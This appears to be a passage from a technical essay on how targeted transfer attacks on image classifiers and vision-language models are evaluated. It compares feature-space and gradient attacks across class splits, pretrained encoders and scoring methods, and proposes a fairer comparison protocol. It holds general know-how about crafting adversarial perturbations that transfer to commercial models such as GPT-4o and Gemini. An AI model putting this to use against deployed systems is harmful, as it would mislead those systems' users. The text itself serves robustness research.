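FDA averages 26.4% targeted success on the twelve Places365 classes that ImageNet lacks, compared with 21.1% in DINS Test 2. On these averages, the ImageNet to Places365 test looks easier, although Inkawhich and colleagues presented it as their more complex test and warned that its many fine-grained classes might be harder to target individually.

The gap may be due to chance. If each pair of target and proxy counts as one observation, the 5.3-point difference has a 95% interval from about −8 to 19 points. The medians are nearly equal, at 20.8% and 20.5%. Even a precisely measured gap would be hard to interpret, because the two experiments differ in many ways besides difficulty.

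| | DINS Test 2 | ImageNet to Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's classes | 15 | 365 |
| Possible target-proxy pairs | 225 | 365,000 |
| Pairs tested | 10 | 20 (12 with a class ImageNet lacks) |
| Victim's classes attacked | 7 of 15 | 20 of 365 |
| Surrogates | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 |
| Surrogates' training images | about 97,500, in 15 classes | about 1.28 million, in 1,000 classes |
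| Layers FDA attacks, over all surrogates | 8 | 13 |
| TMIM's error rate | 24–30% | 53–64% |

A third surrogate and a much larger training set probably help the attacker on Places365. In the Restricted-ImageNet experiment, a surrogate with 20 super-classes did nearly twice as well against the same victim as one with 15. But the finer classes in Places365 make each target narrower, which should hurt the attacker.

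### Fragile victims

The last row of the table may explain most of the puzzle. An attack's targeted success rate is its error rate multiplied by the share of errors that land on the target. For FDA, the averages work out as

$$\text{Test 2: } 54.5\% \times 39\% \approx 21\%, \qquad \text{Places365: } 83.7\% \times 32\% \approx 26\%.$$

On Places365, a smaller share of the errors hits the target, but the victims make far more errors. If they made errors only as often as the Test 2 victims and the share stayed at 32%, FDA would score about 17%, below its Test 2 result. This estimate is rough because the share would probably change if the victims were harder to fool.

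FDA arguably steers images better on Places365, even though a smaller share of the errors land on the target class. That share is 32% with 364 possible wrong classes, compared with 39% with only 14. The Places365 victims are also easy to fool into making errors, and an average targeted success rate combines this with how well FDA steers those errors toward the target.

### Choosing the pairs

A larger label space gives the tester more pairs to choose from. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked the strongest pairs in the matrix for DINS, but for Places365 they chose twenty of many promising pairs without stating a selection rule.

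Adding classes can make an environment look easier even if it makes the average target harder, because a larger pool of class pairs offers more chances to find an unusually good one. As an invented example, suppose the quality of pairs follows a bell curve and the tester always picks the best. The best 10 of 225 pairs average about 2.1 standard deviations above the typical pair, while the best 20 of 365,000 average about 4.1. This example is simplified, since real pairs don't follow a bell curve and the class correspondence matrix is an imperfect guide to success, as the boat proxy showed.

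Comparing equal shares of the victim's classes instead makes DINS look easier to attack. Twenty of 365 classes is 5.5%, which is less than one class in a DINS environment. FDA reaches the best Test 2 target, large-vehicle, on 44.8% of images, compared with an average of 33.3% for all twenty Places365 targets. However, this comparison favours DINS because large-vehicle was chosen for having the highest success rate.

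There is also a narrower concern about selection, because the VGG-19 whose matrix supplied the DINS pairs is one of the six victims in the averages. It is the second-easiest victim to steer in both tests, but leaving it out lowers FDA's average only from 32.5% to 31.4% in Test 1 and from 21.1% to 20.8% in Test 2. On Places365, if the DenseNet that supplied the matrix was the DenseNet-161 victim, leaving it out lowers the average for the twelve classes from 26.4% to 24.5%.

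Using the victim's matrix to choose a proxy is a legitimate part of the attack, since a real attacker would do the same. But using it to select which target classes to average over limits the score to targets that already looked promising, and how promising they had to look depends on the size of the label space.

### Points or ratios

Even when both attacks are tested on the same victims and pairs, the size of one attack's lead depends on the scale used to measure it. The table compares FDA with TMIM in each environment. The last column compares them after subtracting the even-spread chance rate from both scores.

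| Environment | FDA (%) | TMIM (%) | Lead in points | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINS Test 1 | 32.5 | 7.3 | 25.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| DINS Test 2 | 21.1 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Places365, classes ImageNet lacks | 26.4 | 2.3 | 24.1 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Places365, classes in both datasets | 43.7 | 3.1 | 40.6 | 14.0 | 14.7 |

FDA's lead on the twelve Places365 classes is about the same as in Test 1 when measured in points, but more than twice as large when measured as a ratio. Someone could cite the ratios to argue that feature-space attacks matter most when the two datasets are very different, or the points to argue that the environment makes little difference.

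The scale also affects how clearly the environments differ. With each pair as one observation, FDA's lead is 8.2 points larger on the twelve Places365 classes than in Test 2, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 20, so the difference in points is not clear. Measured as a ratio and averaged on a logarithmic scale so that no single pair dominates, the lead is about six times larger on Places365, with an interval from roughly 3 to 14, which is a clear difference.

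The ratios are large mainly because TMIM scores so low on Places365. An even spread of errors would by itself give TMIM about two points on DINS and less than 0.2 points on Places365. Subtracting these points raises the DINS ratios slightly and makes the ratios for Tests 1 and 2 equal, but most of the gap between the DINS and Places365 ratios remains.

Ratios are also unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. For the baseball field, FDA scores 22.0% and TMIM 0.1%, a ratio of 220. But the 0.1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which puts the ratio anywhere from about 150 to 440. Percentage-point differences have the opposite weakness. They can't exceed the better attack's score, so they look small on hard targets however the attacks compare.

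Differences in percentage points are usually more useful to an attacker than ratios, because they show how many more images per hundred succeed. Ratios may be better for studying why one attack transfers and another doesn't, as long as both attacks score well above chance. Reporting both rates lets readers calculate either measure.

### Which rankings hold

The ranking of the two attacks is much more stable than the size of the lead. FDA has the higher targeted success in 40 of the 41 pairs across DINS and Places365. When the results are split by victim, it has the higher success in 179 of 186 combinations of pair and victim, and six of the seven exceptions have clothing as the target. The pairs share surrogates, victims and many of the starting images, so these are not 186 independent tests, but this is still the most consistent result in these environments.

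One attack's small lead over another can also hold across environments. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* tests TMIM+SGM, a variant of TMIM that changes how gradients flow through the surrogate's skip connections (links that let information bypass some layers). TMIM+SGM has higher targeted success than TMIM for all eight pairs of full-ImageNet models and all nine combinations in the Restricted-ImageNet experiment, often by only a point or two.

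The +xent term helps FDA transfer between two full-ImageNet models but hurts it when the victim has only 15 broad classes. A tester who chose the version of FDA that did best in a shared-label test would therefore choose the wrong one for the 15-class victim.

One attack may keep its lead over another in a new environment when that lead doesn't depend on what the environment changes. The +xent term relies on the surrogate's class boundaries, which a disjoint environment changes directly, whereas TMIM+SGM changes how the gradient is calculated and FDA mostly avoids the output layer. This explanation fits the published results, but it was worked out after seeing them, so it still needs testing on attacks whose rankings are not yet known.

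### A stronger baseline

FDA's lead also depends on how strong TMIM was. Both attacks ran for 10 iterations in every environment, while the benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 300 for targeted attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that researchers overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks too early. The 2021 paper that introduced DINS cites that preprint but doesn't test its attack.

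Zhao and colleagues combine momentum with two other techniques. One smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. The other, called input diversity, randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. They also compare three losses: cross-entropy, the logit loss, and Po+Trip, a more complicated loss designed to keep gradients from shrinking. The table shows targeted success rates, in percent, in a shared-label test on ImageNet.

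| Surrogate and victim | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Po+Trip | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 3.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |

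The three losses look equally good at 20 iterations from the ResNet-50, but they are 30 points apart at 300. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), which builds on the same code, reports 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% for the logit loss on what seems to be the same pair of networks, so the pattern is at least repeatable. More iterations don't help every attack, though, and cross-entropy from the VGG-16 has little success at any iteration count.

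#### Why the loss matters

The logit loss is the negative of the surrogate's raw score for the target class, $L = -z_t$. Its gradient with respect to that score is always −1. For cross-entropy, the same gradient is $f_t(x) - 1$, which approaches zero as the surrogate's probability for the target, $f_t(x)$, approaches 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that cross-entropy attacks therefore stop improving while logit attacks keep improving.

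This explanation is probably incomplete, because the momentum update rescales every gradient to a standard size. Unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, its size should matter less than its direction. Dividing the cross-entropy gradient by $1 - f_t$ shows the difference in direction:

$$\frac{\nabla_x H}{1-f_t} = -\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{f_j}{1-f_t}\, \nabla_x z_j .$$

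Because the weights in the sum add up to 1, cross-entropy raises the target's score relative to a weighted average of the other classes' scores, whereas the logit loss only raises the target's score.

In a disjoint environment, the victim has none of the surrogate's classes. If an attacker targets the victim's "snake" class using the surrogate's "lizard" class as a proxy, cross-entropy also pushes the image away from whichever of the surrogate's other classes most resemble a lizard at that point, perhaps "turtle" or "fish". This may not help against a victim without those classes, as with the +xent term. If so, the logit loss would have an extra advantage on DINS. Running TMIM with each loss through the same proxies would test this.

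#### What longer attacks would change

Simply running TMIM for 300 iterations would probably not be enough. Zhao and colleagues found that input diversity alone substantially helped targeted transfer, while momentum alone or gradient smoothing alone did little. Their comparison with FDA also supports this. It starts from random noise and doesn't limit the perturbation, a setting that *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* introduced with 200 iterations per image. In that paper, a cross-entropy attack without input diversity reached 10.1% from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121, and FDA(4)+xent reached 65.8%. With the same number of iterations, Zhao and colleagues got 69.3% from cross-entropy and 84.1% from the logit loss. The increase from 10.1% to 69.3% therefore most likely comes from input diversity and gradient smoothing.

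The comparison with FDA is also incomplete. FDA's score comes from the earlier paper because its code had not been released, and FDA ran without input diversity, which might have improved its score too. Results with an unlimited perturbation also don't show how the attacks compare at 16/255.

The comparison lacks a test of the logit attack with input diversity on DINS. In shared-label tests on this pair of architectures, though with different images, the combined changes raise an output-layer attack's success rate from about 3% to more than 70%. That improvement is far larger than FDA's lead on DINS, so even part of it could easily reverse the ranking if it carried over. However, the surrogate's output layer is less useful when the classes differ, and FDA might gain just as much from more iterations. The 40 wins in 41 pairs show only that FDA beats TMIM when both run for 10 iterations without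 input diversity.

A little evidence comes from a victim with a different label space. Zhao and colleagues submitted 100 altered images per attack to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service that returns up to ten labels per image. Its labels don't match ImageNet's, so the researchers counted labels with similar meanings as the same class. Most targets therefore had at least a close counterpart in the surrogates' label space, unlike in DINS. The target appeared among the returned labels for 18% of images with the logit loss, 8% with Po+Trip and 7% with cross-entropy. This order matches most of the shared-label results, although the sample is small and the scoring generous.

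The experiment on DINS would need only modest compute. Zhao and colleagues report about three seconds per image for 300 iterations on a single graphics card. At that speed, the 21 DINS pairs, with 3,500 eligible images each, would take about 61 hours, or perhaps twice as long with two surrogates.

#### Other settings that reverse the order

In shared-label tests, Zhao and colleagues found that changing a single setting can reverse the ranking of two attacks. When they attacked several surrogates at once, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 iterations but lost by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. TTP, which trains a generator for each target class, beat the logit attack by 79.6% to 75.9% at a perturbation limit of 16/255 but lost by 37.5% to 44.5% at 8/255.

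The third setting is how plausible the target is for the clean image. When the target was the model's second choice, cross-entropy reached 89.9% and the logit loss 83.8%. When it was the last of 1,000 classes, the rates fell to 25.1% and 52.8%. Comparisons across environments should therefore report the target's rank in the victim's predictions for the clean images as a fraction of the number of classes, because tenth place is in the bottom half of 15 classes but the top 1% of 1,000.

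A tester can't use a very large number of iterations everywhere, because the best count depends on the attack, the surrogate and the victim. *LGV* (2022) describes an attack that uses many versions of a surrogate, saved while training it for ten more passes through the data. Against some victims, this attack's success is already falling by 50 iterations, while an attack using only the original surrogate peaks at about that point.

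### How the surrogate was trained

The DINS and Places365 surrogates all had ordinary training, so differences in surrogate training don't explain the puzzle. But such differences could easily distort a comparison with newer work, where the surrogate may be adversarially trained.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained models of 36 architectures. Their main comparison used four small models as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, in percent, after an untargeted attack at 16/255. Lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

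| Surrogate's training | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarial | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better by 6 points against ordinary victims and by 35 points against adversarially trained ones. Comparisons within a column are sound because the victims and clean images are the same. Comparing across a row is riskier because the scores include images that the victim got wrong before the attack, and adversarially trained models usually make more of those mistakes.

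The strength of the adversarial training also matters. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) attacked a Swin-B, a vision transformer, using ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in the size of the perturbations they were trained on. The Swin-B misclassified 41.2% of images with an ordinary surrogate, 88.4% with one trained on perturbations of up to 0.5/255, and 44.4% with one trained on perturbations of up to 8/255. Switching to a slightly robust surrogate can therefore more than double an untargeted score, even if the attack stays the same.

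The surrogate's training can also change which attack is better. In Jiang and Chen's main ImageNet test, input diversity raised the average misclassification rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one. Input diversity made Zhao and colleagues' baseline much stronger, but it could therefore weaken that baseline on a robust surrogate. This reversal also depends on the environment. On CIFAR-100, the effect was within 1.5 points of zero, and on CIFAR-10, input diversity no longer weakened attacks from one robust surrogate when the victim was also robust.

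These attacks are untargeted and the models share classes, so the size of either effect on DINS is unknown. Still, if one paper reports FDA from an ordinary surrogate and another reports a new attack from a slightly robust one, the difference between the two scores is very weak evidence about the attacks themselves.

The choice of code library can also change the result. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same momentum attack, with the same surrogate and victim, in two libraries and got 68.6% and 42.2%. That 26-point gap is slightly larger than FDA's average lead over TMIM in DINS Test 1. The libraries differ in their default number of iterations, step size and image preparation.

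### A protocol for comparing attacks

A comparison needs to vary only the attack within each environment and then be repeated in other environments. The procedure proposed below combines the safeguards discussed so far.

1. Build several class splits with measured overlap, and add at least one dataset pair. Train surrogates and victims before running any attack.
2. Decide which target classes to attack without looking at the victims' answers. With 15 classes, the tester can attack all of them. With 365, a random sample is better than the most promising twenty.
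3. Fix a proxy for each target before computing any perturbation. Attacks that use a proxy should share it, with the same clean queries allowed for finding it.
4. Tune each attack separately for each surrogate, using only models on the attacker's side. Tuning should cover the loss, input diversity, number of iterations and any layers. Every attack should get a similar amount of tuning.
5. Run every attack on the same surrogates, starting images, targets and victims, in one code library. Save the scores at 10, 100 and 300 iterations.
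6. For each pair, subtract one attack's score from the other's, and only then average. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling pairs, keeping pairs with the same target together.

The four-split, 16-model design described earlier would provide eight combinations of surrogate and victim groups. Attacking all 15 targets in each combination gives 120 pairs. With 330 images per pair, each attack needs 39,600 perturbations. At Zhao and colleagues' speed, 300 iterations would take about 33 hours, or perhaps twice that with two surrogates. The design needs less computation than running 300 iterations on the original 21 DINS pairs, and it avoids choosing targets by how promising they look.

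The choice of what to resample determines which claims the result can support. For one robust surrogate and one victim, Jiang and Chen estimate the effect of input diversity as −19.0 points, with an interval about 5 points wide when they resample images. Averaged over four victims, the effect is −12.1 points, with an interval nearly 10 points wide when they resample victims. A claim about other victims should use the wider interval. Resampling splits would be unreliable with only four of them, so the tester should report the result for each split separately and check whether the ranking changes.

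A reader needs the following information to compare the results with those from another environment:

- the class lists, the overlap scores, and every model's accuracy on clean images
- where the weights came from, what data the models trained on, and whether the training was adversarial and how strong
- how the tester chose targets and proxies, how many pairs were possible, and how many clean queries the attacker used
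- the perturbation limit, step size, loss, input transformations, layers, and code library with its version
- the error rate, targeted success rate and measured chance rate for every pair and victim, at each iteration count
- which images count towards the scores, such as only those the victim classified correctly beforehand
- the difference between attacks in points and as a ratio, with intervals and a statement of what was resampled

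## Class splits for models pretrained on web-scale data

The DINS models all start from random weights. Many image models now start from an encoder already trained to turn images into useful features, often the image encoder of CLIP, the OpenAI model that CGNC uses to represent class names. Fine-tuning this encoder on group A of Test 1 gives it 15 output classes but doesn't erase what it had already learned about snakes. So even when the split gives two models different labels, they have probably learned about some of the same classes.

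*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a search for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. The median overlap across the test datasets was 2.2%, and the highest 21.5%. According to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024), the search found no significant overlap for ImageNet. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the analysis "not rigorous" and says the real overlap is probably higher. Because OpenAI hasn't released the training set, that paper's own search was limited to YFCC100M, a public collection it describes as a subset of the training set.

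For a class split, shared concepts matter more than copied photographs. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs given only the class names, which it could hardly do unless it had learned about snakes and spaniels from other pictures. Two models can therefore share every concept in DINS even if neither trained on any DINS photographs.

### Two copies of one encoder

Suppose a tester takes two copies of CLIP's image encoder, fine-tunes one on group A and the other on group B, and attacks the second from the first. In the simplest version, the encoder $h$ stays frozen and each copy gets only a new last layer. The victim's answer is then $r_B(h(x))$, where $r_B$ is the layer trained on group B. If the attacker finds a perturbation that gives the image the same features as a snake photograph $x_t$, so that $h(x+\delta) = h(x_t)$, then

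$$r_B(h(x+\delta)) = r_B(h(x_t)).$$

The victim assigns the altered image the same label as the snake photograph. The attacker needs no proxy class and doesn't use the labels in group A. In practice the features match only approximately, and fine-tuning the whole encoder makes the two copies differ more, but the attacker still starts with nearly all of the victim's weights.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much this helps. They fine-tuned 352 models from 21 families of public encoders, using four datasets and four fine-tuning methods, and compared about 20,000 surrogate-victim pairs from the same family. Their simplest attack uses only the original encoder and pushes an image's features away from their clean values. It outperformed a strong attack that queries the victim, and often came close to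 an attack computed on the victim itself.

A high transfer rate between the two DINS copies would therefore show that an attacker who knows which public encoder a company used may not need to know the company's classes. That would matter in practice, but it wouldn't show that a model can imitate a class it never learned, or that two independently trained models have the same weaknesses. To separate these explanations, the tester could repeat the attack with the four pairs below, which all use the same architecture and are trained or fine-tuned on groups A and B.

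| Pair of networks | What this pair lacks compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one encoder | – |
| Two encoders pretrained separately on the same web images | Shared starting weights |
| Two encoders pretrained on different web images | Shared pretraining images |
| Two networks trained from random weights, as in DINS | Web pretraining |

No published study seems to have run all four on a class split, but two cover parts of the comparison. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), attacks on eye and radiology images transferred much better between networks pretrained on ImageNet than between randomly initialised ones. On pathology images, where pretraining hadn't improved accuracy, attacks transferred better between the randomly initialised networks. The tester therefore can't assume that pretraining raises the score. *As Firm As Their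 Foundations* (2024) compares surrogates with the same architecture but different pretraining. Attacks made on surrogates trained on image-text pairs transferred far better to models built on CLIP than attacks made on surrogates trained as classifiers. Training data with captions usually also comes from the web, so either the captions or the web images could be the cause.

### Classes as a list of prompts

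CLIP can also work as a classifier without any fine-tuning. A second encoder $g$ turns text into features of the same kind, and the user writes a list $L$ of prompts such as "a photo of a snake". The classifier returns the prompt whose features are closest to the image's:

$$v_L(x) = \arg\max_{c \in L}\ \cos\left(h(x), g(c)\right).$$

A tester can give two identical copies of CLIP non-overlapping label spaces by typing two lists of class names that share no entries. An attacker who uses CLIP as the surrogate also doesn't have to work around a missing target class, because they can add the class by typing its name.

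The choice of list also affects the score. A targeted attack succeeds if the target prompt is closer to the image than every other prompt in $L$. Adding prompts can only make this harder, so a short list favours the attack. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed perturbation per target text to every image, with a limit of 12/255. They added the target text to each dataset's class list as an extra class. The strongest version succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, 57.2% of ImageNet images and 54.5% of Stanford Cars images.

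The number of classes can't explain all of this, since CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as STL-10 but a higher success rate (99.8% against 92.7%). Image size may also matter. CIFAR images are tiny, so once the tester enlarges them, they contain little fine detail to compete with the perturbation.

The results were weaker in a second test in the same paper. Huang and colleagues hid one altered photograph among the 3,900 in a captioned collection called MSCOCO and used the target text as a search query. With the strongest version of the attack, the altered photograph ranked about 168th on average, in the top 5% but far from first. A few complete failures could have made the average much worse, so the median rank should be reported too.

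Some prompts also attract errors. When Huang and colleagues applied a perturbation made without any target, one CLIP encoder labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images "ray". If "ray" had been the target in a test, the targeted success rate would have been almost perfect. The control runs proposed for DINS would reveal this problem, and they could reuse the existing perturbations for the ten target texts in the X-Transfer experiments.

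### Scoring free text

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in sentences, so it has no class list. Testers have to decide what counts as a successful attack, and they mostly use caption similarity, keyword matching or a judging model.

Caption similarity compares the answer with a reference sentence. BLEU-1 counts shared words, while BLEU-4 also requires shared runs of up to four words. Two published answers to X-Transfer's perturbations show how each score can be misleading. For the target "A great white shark flying over a bridge", the model LLaVA answered "A shark is flying over a city." The longest shared run is three words, so the answer scores zero on BLEU-4 under the standard formula, although the attack nearly worked. For the target "I am going to destroy all of your belongings", OpenFlamingo answered "I am all of those things." Four of its six words are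 in the target, which gives it a BLEU-1 score of about 40 out of 100, although it does not convey the target's meaning.

BLEU-1 also makes the differences between attacks look smaller. In a captioning test, *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports BLEU-1 scores of 38.9 for a weak baseline and 46.5 for its own attack. On CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive words, the same two attacks score 3.4 and 20.3.

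For untargeted attacks, X-Transfer's success rate is the fall in the caption score as a share of the clean score:

$$\frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A rate of 53% therefore means that the CIDEr score fell by about half, not that half of the captions were wrong. A correct caption in unusual words lowers the score, while one that calls a dog a cat may lower it only slightly. *XSPA* (2026) argues that word-overlap measures often miss changes in meaning and uses a judge based on GPT-4 instead.

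Keyword matching is easier to check by hand. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) proposes a keyword matching rate to make scoring less subjective, and reports it alongside a score from a GPT model. The result depends on which words count and how many must appear. If the keywords were "shark", "flying" and "bridge", an answer about "a large fish above a river crossing" would match none, while "this is not a shark" would match one.

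A judging model can recognise synonyms, but its instructions determine how close a match must be to count as success. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues showed the victim the altered image with the target text and asked whether the text was highly, partially or not relevant. They counted both "highly" and "partially" as success. This test is lenient because the model never has to produce the target itself and a vague match is enough. However, two weak baselines scored between 0% and 2%, so the question alone doesn't explain the successes. The victim also acts as the judge in this test. A separate judge that sees the altered image may be fooled too, so it is safer to give the judge only the victim's answer and the target text.

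*VisInject* (2026) gives separate scores for changing the model's answer and for producing the answer the attacker chose. It notes that AnyAttack can aim at any target image but cannot encode a specific output phrase. Li and colleagues found that when attacks from earlier methods failed, the victim models often gave vague descriptions such as "blurry". For AnyAttack, this happened in 13% of failures on GPT-4o and 76% on Gemini 2.0. A score that counts any change in the answer could treat many of these failures as successes.

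According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), captions often depend on small patches of the image, while answers to questions are more sensitive to how image regions match the words. The same perturbation can therefore score differently on the two tasks, even against the same model.

### What recent tests kept apart

The table compares three of the main claims from the past two years. The percentages in the last column are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

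| Attack | Surrogates | What the test kept apart | How it scored success | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Transfer | Up to 64 CLIP-type encoders | No victim's image encoder is among the surrogates | Relative fall in accuracy or caption score | 75.6% average fall in accuracy (nine encoders, eight datasets); 28.6–64.1% fall in caption score on MSCOCO (four vision-language models) |
| AnyAttack | One CLIP encoder and two auxiliary models | The victim's weights | Retrieval of the target's caption; relevance as judged by the victim | 33–36% average retrieval on MSCOCO (three CLIP encoders); 31% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 38% on GPT-4o mini |
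| M-Attack, from Li and colleagues | Several encoders, including three CLIP variants | The victim's weights; its training data is undisclosed | Keyword matching and a GPT judge | Over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 |

None of these tests separates the concepts that the two models learned. Huang and colleagues call their setting "strictly black-box" because the pool of surrogates excludes the victims' encoders. However, all four victim encoders that didn't come from OpenAI share a named pretraining dataset with at least one surrogate in the largest pool. Only two of the four share one with a surrogate in the smallest pool, which has 16 surrogates. The average drop in accuracy was 69.2% with the smallest pool and 75.6% with the largest, and some of that difference could come from the extra overlap. Checking whether the drop grew more for the two newly overlapping victims than for the five from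 OpenAI would test this.

Datasets with different names may share images. One of X-Transfer's surrogates was trained on YFCC15M, a subset of YFCC100M, which also supplied part of CLIP's training data.

The four vision-language models are also less varied than they look, because OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share one image encoder, and BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 share another. Yet caption scores on MSCOCO fell by 53.3% for OpenFlamingo and 29.6% for LLaVA, so the rest of the model, or the way it words its captions, makes a large difference. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) treats attacks between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo as black-box transfer across architectures. If its versions of the two models also share an encoder, that test is closer to the example of the two copies.

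AnyAttack trains a generator on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and then fine-tunes it on the datasets used in the tests. Much of its lead depends on the two auxiliary models. Against CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, average retrieval is 33.7% with them and 17.3% without, compared with 15.2% for the best baseline. On a test of whether a sentence fits an image, AnyAttack scores 44.8% with them and 17.5% without, below a baseline's 24.8%. The commercial test used 100 target images, so each rate has a 95% interval of roughly nine points either way. The lead over the best baseline is therefore clear on Gemini (31% against 5%) but less certain on GPT-4o mini (38% against 28%).

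M-Attack has the highest success rates, but nobody outside the companies that built the victim models can say how much those models' training data overlapped with the surrogates'. The same uncertainty affects any claim about closed models, including the claim in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) that its attacks are highly transferable to frontier multimodal models.

Phrases such as "cross-domain" and "dataset transfer" can also suggest more separation than the test provides. In X-Transfer, "cross-domain" means that the perturbation works on images from other datasets. Computing it on MSCOCO instead of ImageNet lowered the average success only from 69.2% to 65.4%, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the surrogate encoders matter much more than the images used to compute the perturbation. In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the dataset-transfer test computes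 a perturbation on LLaVA with images from one dataset and applies it to images from others, but the victim is still LLaVA.

Attack success tends to fall when several things change together. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes perturbations on the task of matching images with text, then tests them on captioning and on locating objects. Every method it compares transfers notably less well across tasks. The paper attributes the drop to differences in data, architecture and objective, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

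### Splitting the pretraining data instead

To recreate a class split for these models, the tester has to separate their pretraining data. It is easiest to start with encoders whose data is documented. X-Transfer gives the pretraining dataset of every CLIP-type encoder it lists, so a tester could already group its model pairs by whether they share a dataset. For public datasets such as LAION, the tester could also search the captions for each DINS concept and count the matches. Counting matches measures the overlap but doesn't remove it, and it is impossible for victim models whose owners keep the data secret.

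Filtering the data before pretraining would come closest to DINS. The tester would remove group B's concepts from the surrogate's data and group A's from the victim's, then train both encoders from random weights. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) used a form of filtering for another purpose. It retrained CLIP on LAION after removing the images most similar to ImageNet test sets, which hurt accuracy more than removing random or dissimilar images did. No published transfer attack seems to have used encoders trained on data filtered this way.

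Removing similar images can also leave the concept in the data, for example in a cartoon snake or a caption that mentions a python. The tester should check that the filtered encoder can no longer pick out snakes when given the word "snake". Training a new last layer is the wrong check, since that layer may recognise snakes using features learned from lizards, and DINS allows that kind of similarity.

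The main obstacle is probably the compute needed for training. The LAION set in that study has roughly 200 million images after deduplication, about 2,000 times as many as a DINS model trains on. Using a smaller collection such as CC12M, with about 12 million captioned images, would reduce that ratio to about 120, but the encoders would be weaker than those in current use.

The filtering could also be partial. In tests of small classifiers by Richards and colleagues, attack success generally rose with the number of shared classes on CIFAR-10 (a correlation of 0.66) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures (0.82). Putting back 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the removed images would produce a similar curve for pretrained encoders. The curve may not be smooth, since some attacks on CIFAR-10 did better with no overlap than with complete overlap.

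A third option is to use data newer than the model. The CLIP paper notes that two of its test datasets, ObjectNet and Hateful Memes, can't overlap with CLIP's training data because their images were created after that data was collected. This is useful for testing accuracy, but new photographs of familiar objects don't give the two models separate concepts. To separate them, the target has to be something that didn't exist when the surrogate's data was collected but did when the victim's was, such as a car model released between the two dates. The surrogate could then be an old public encoder, so only the victim would need recent training data. Nobody seems to have published such a test. It would only measure transfer from the older model to the newer one, and most new car models look a lot like older ones.
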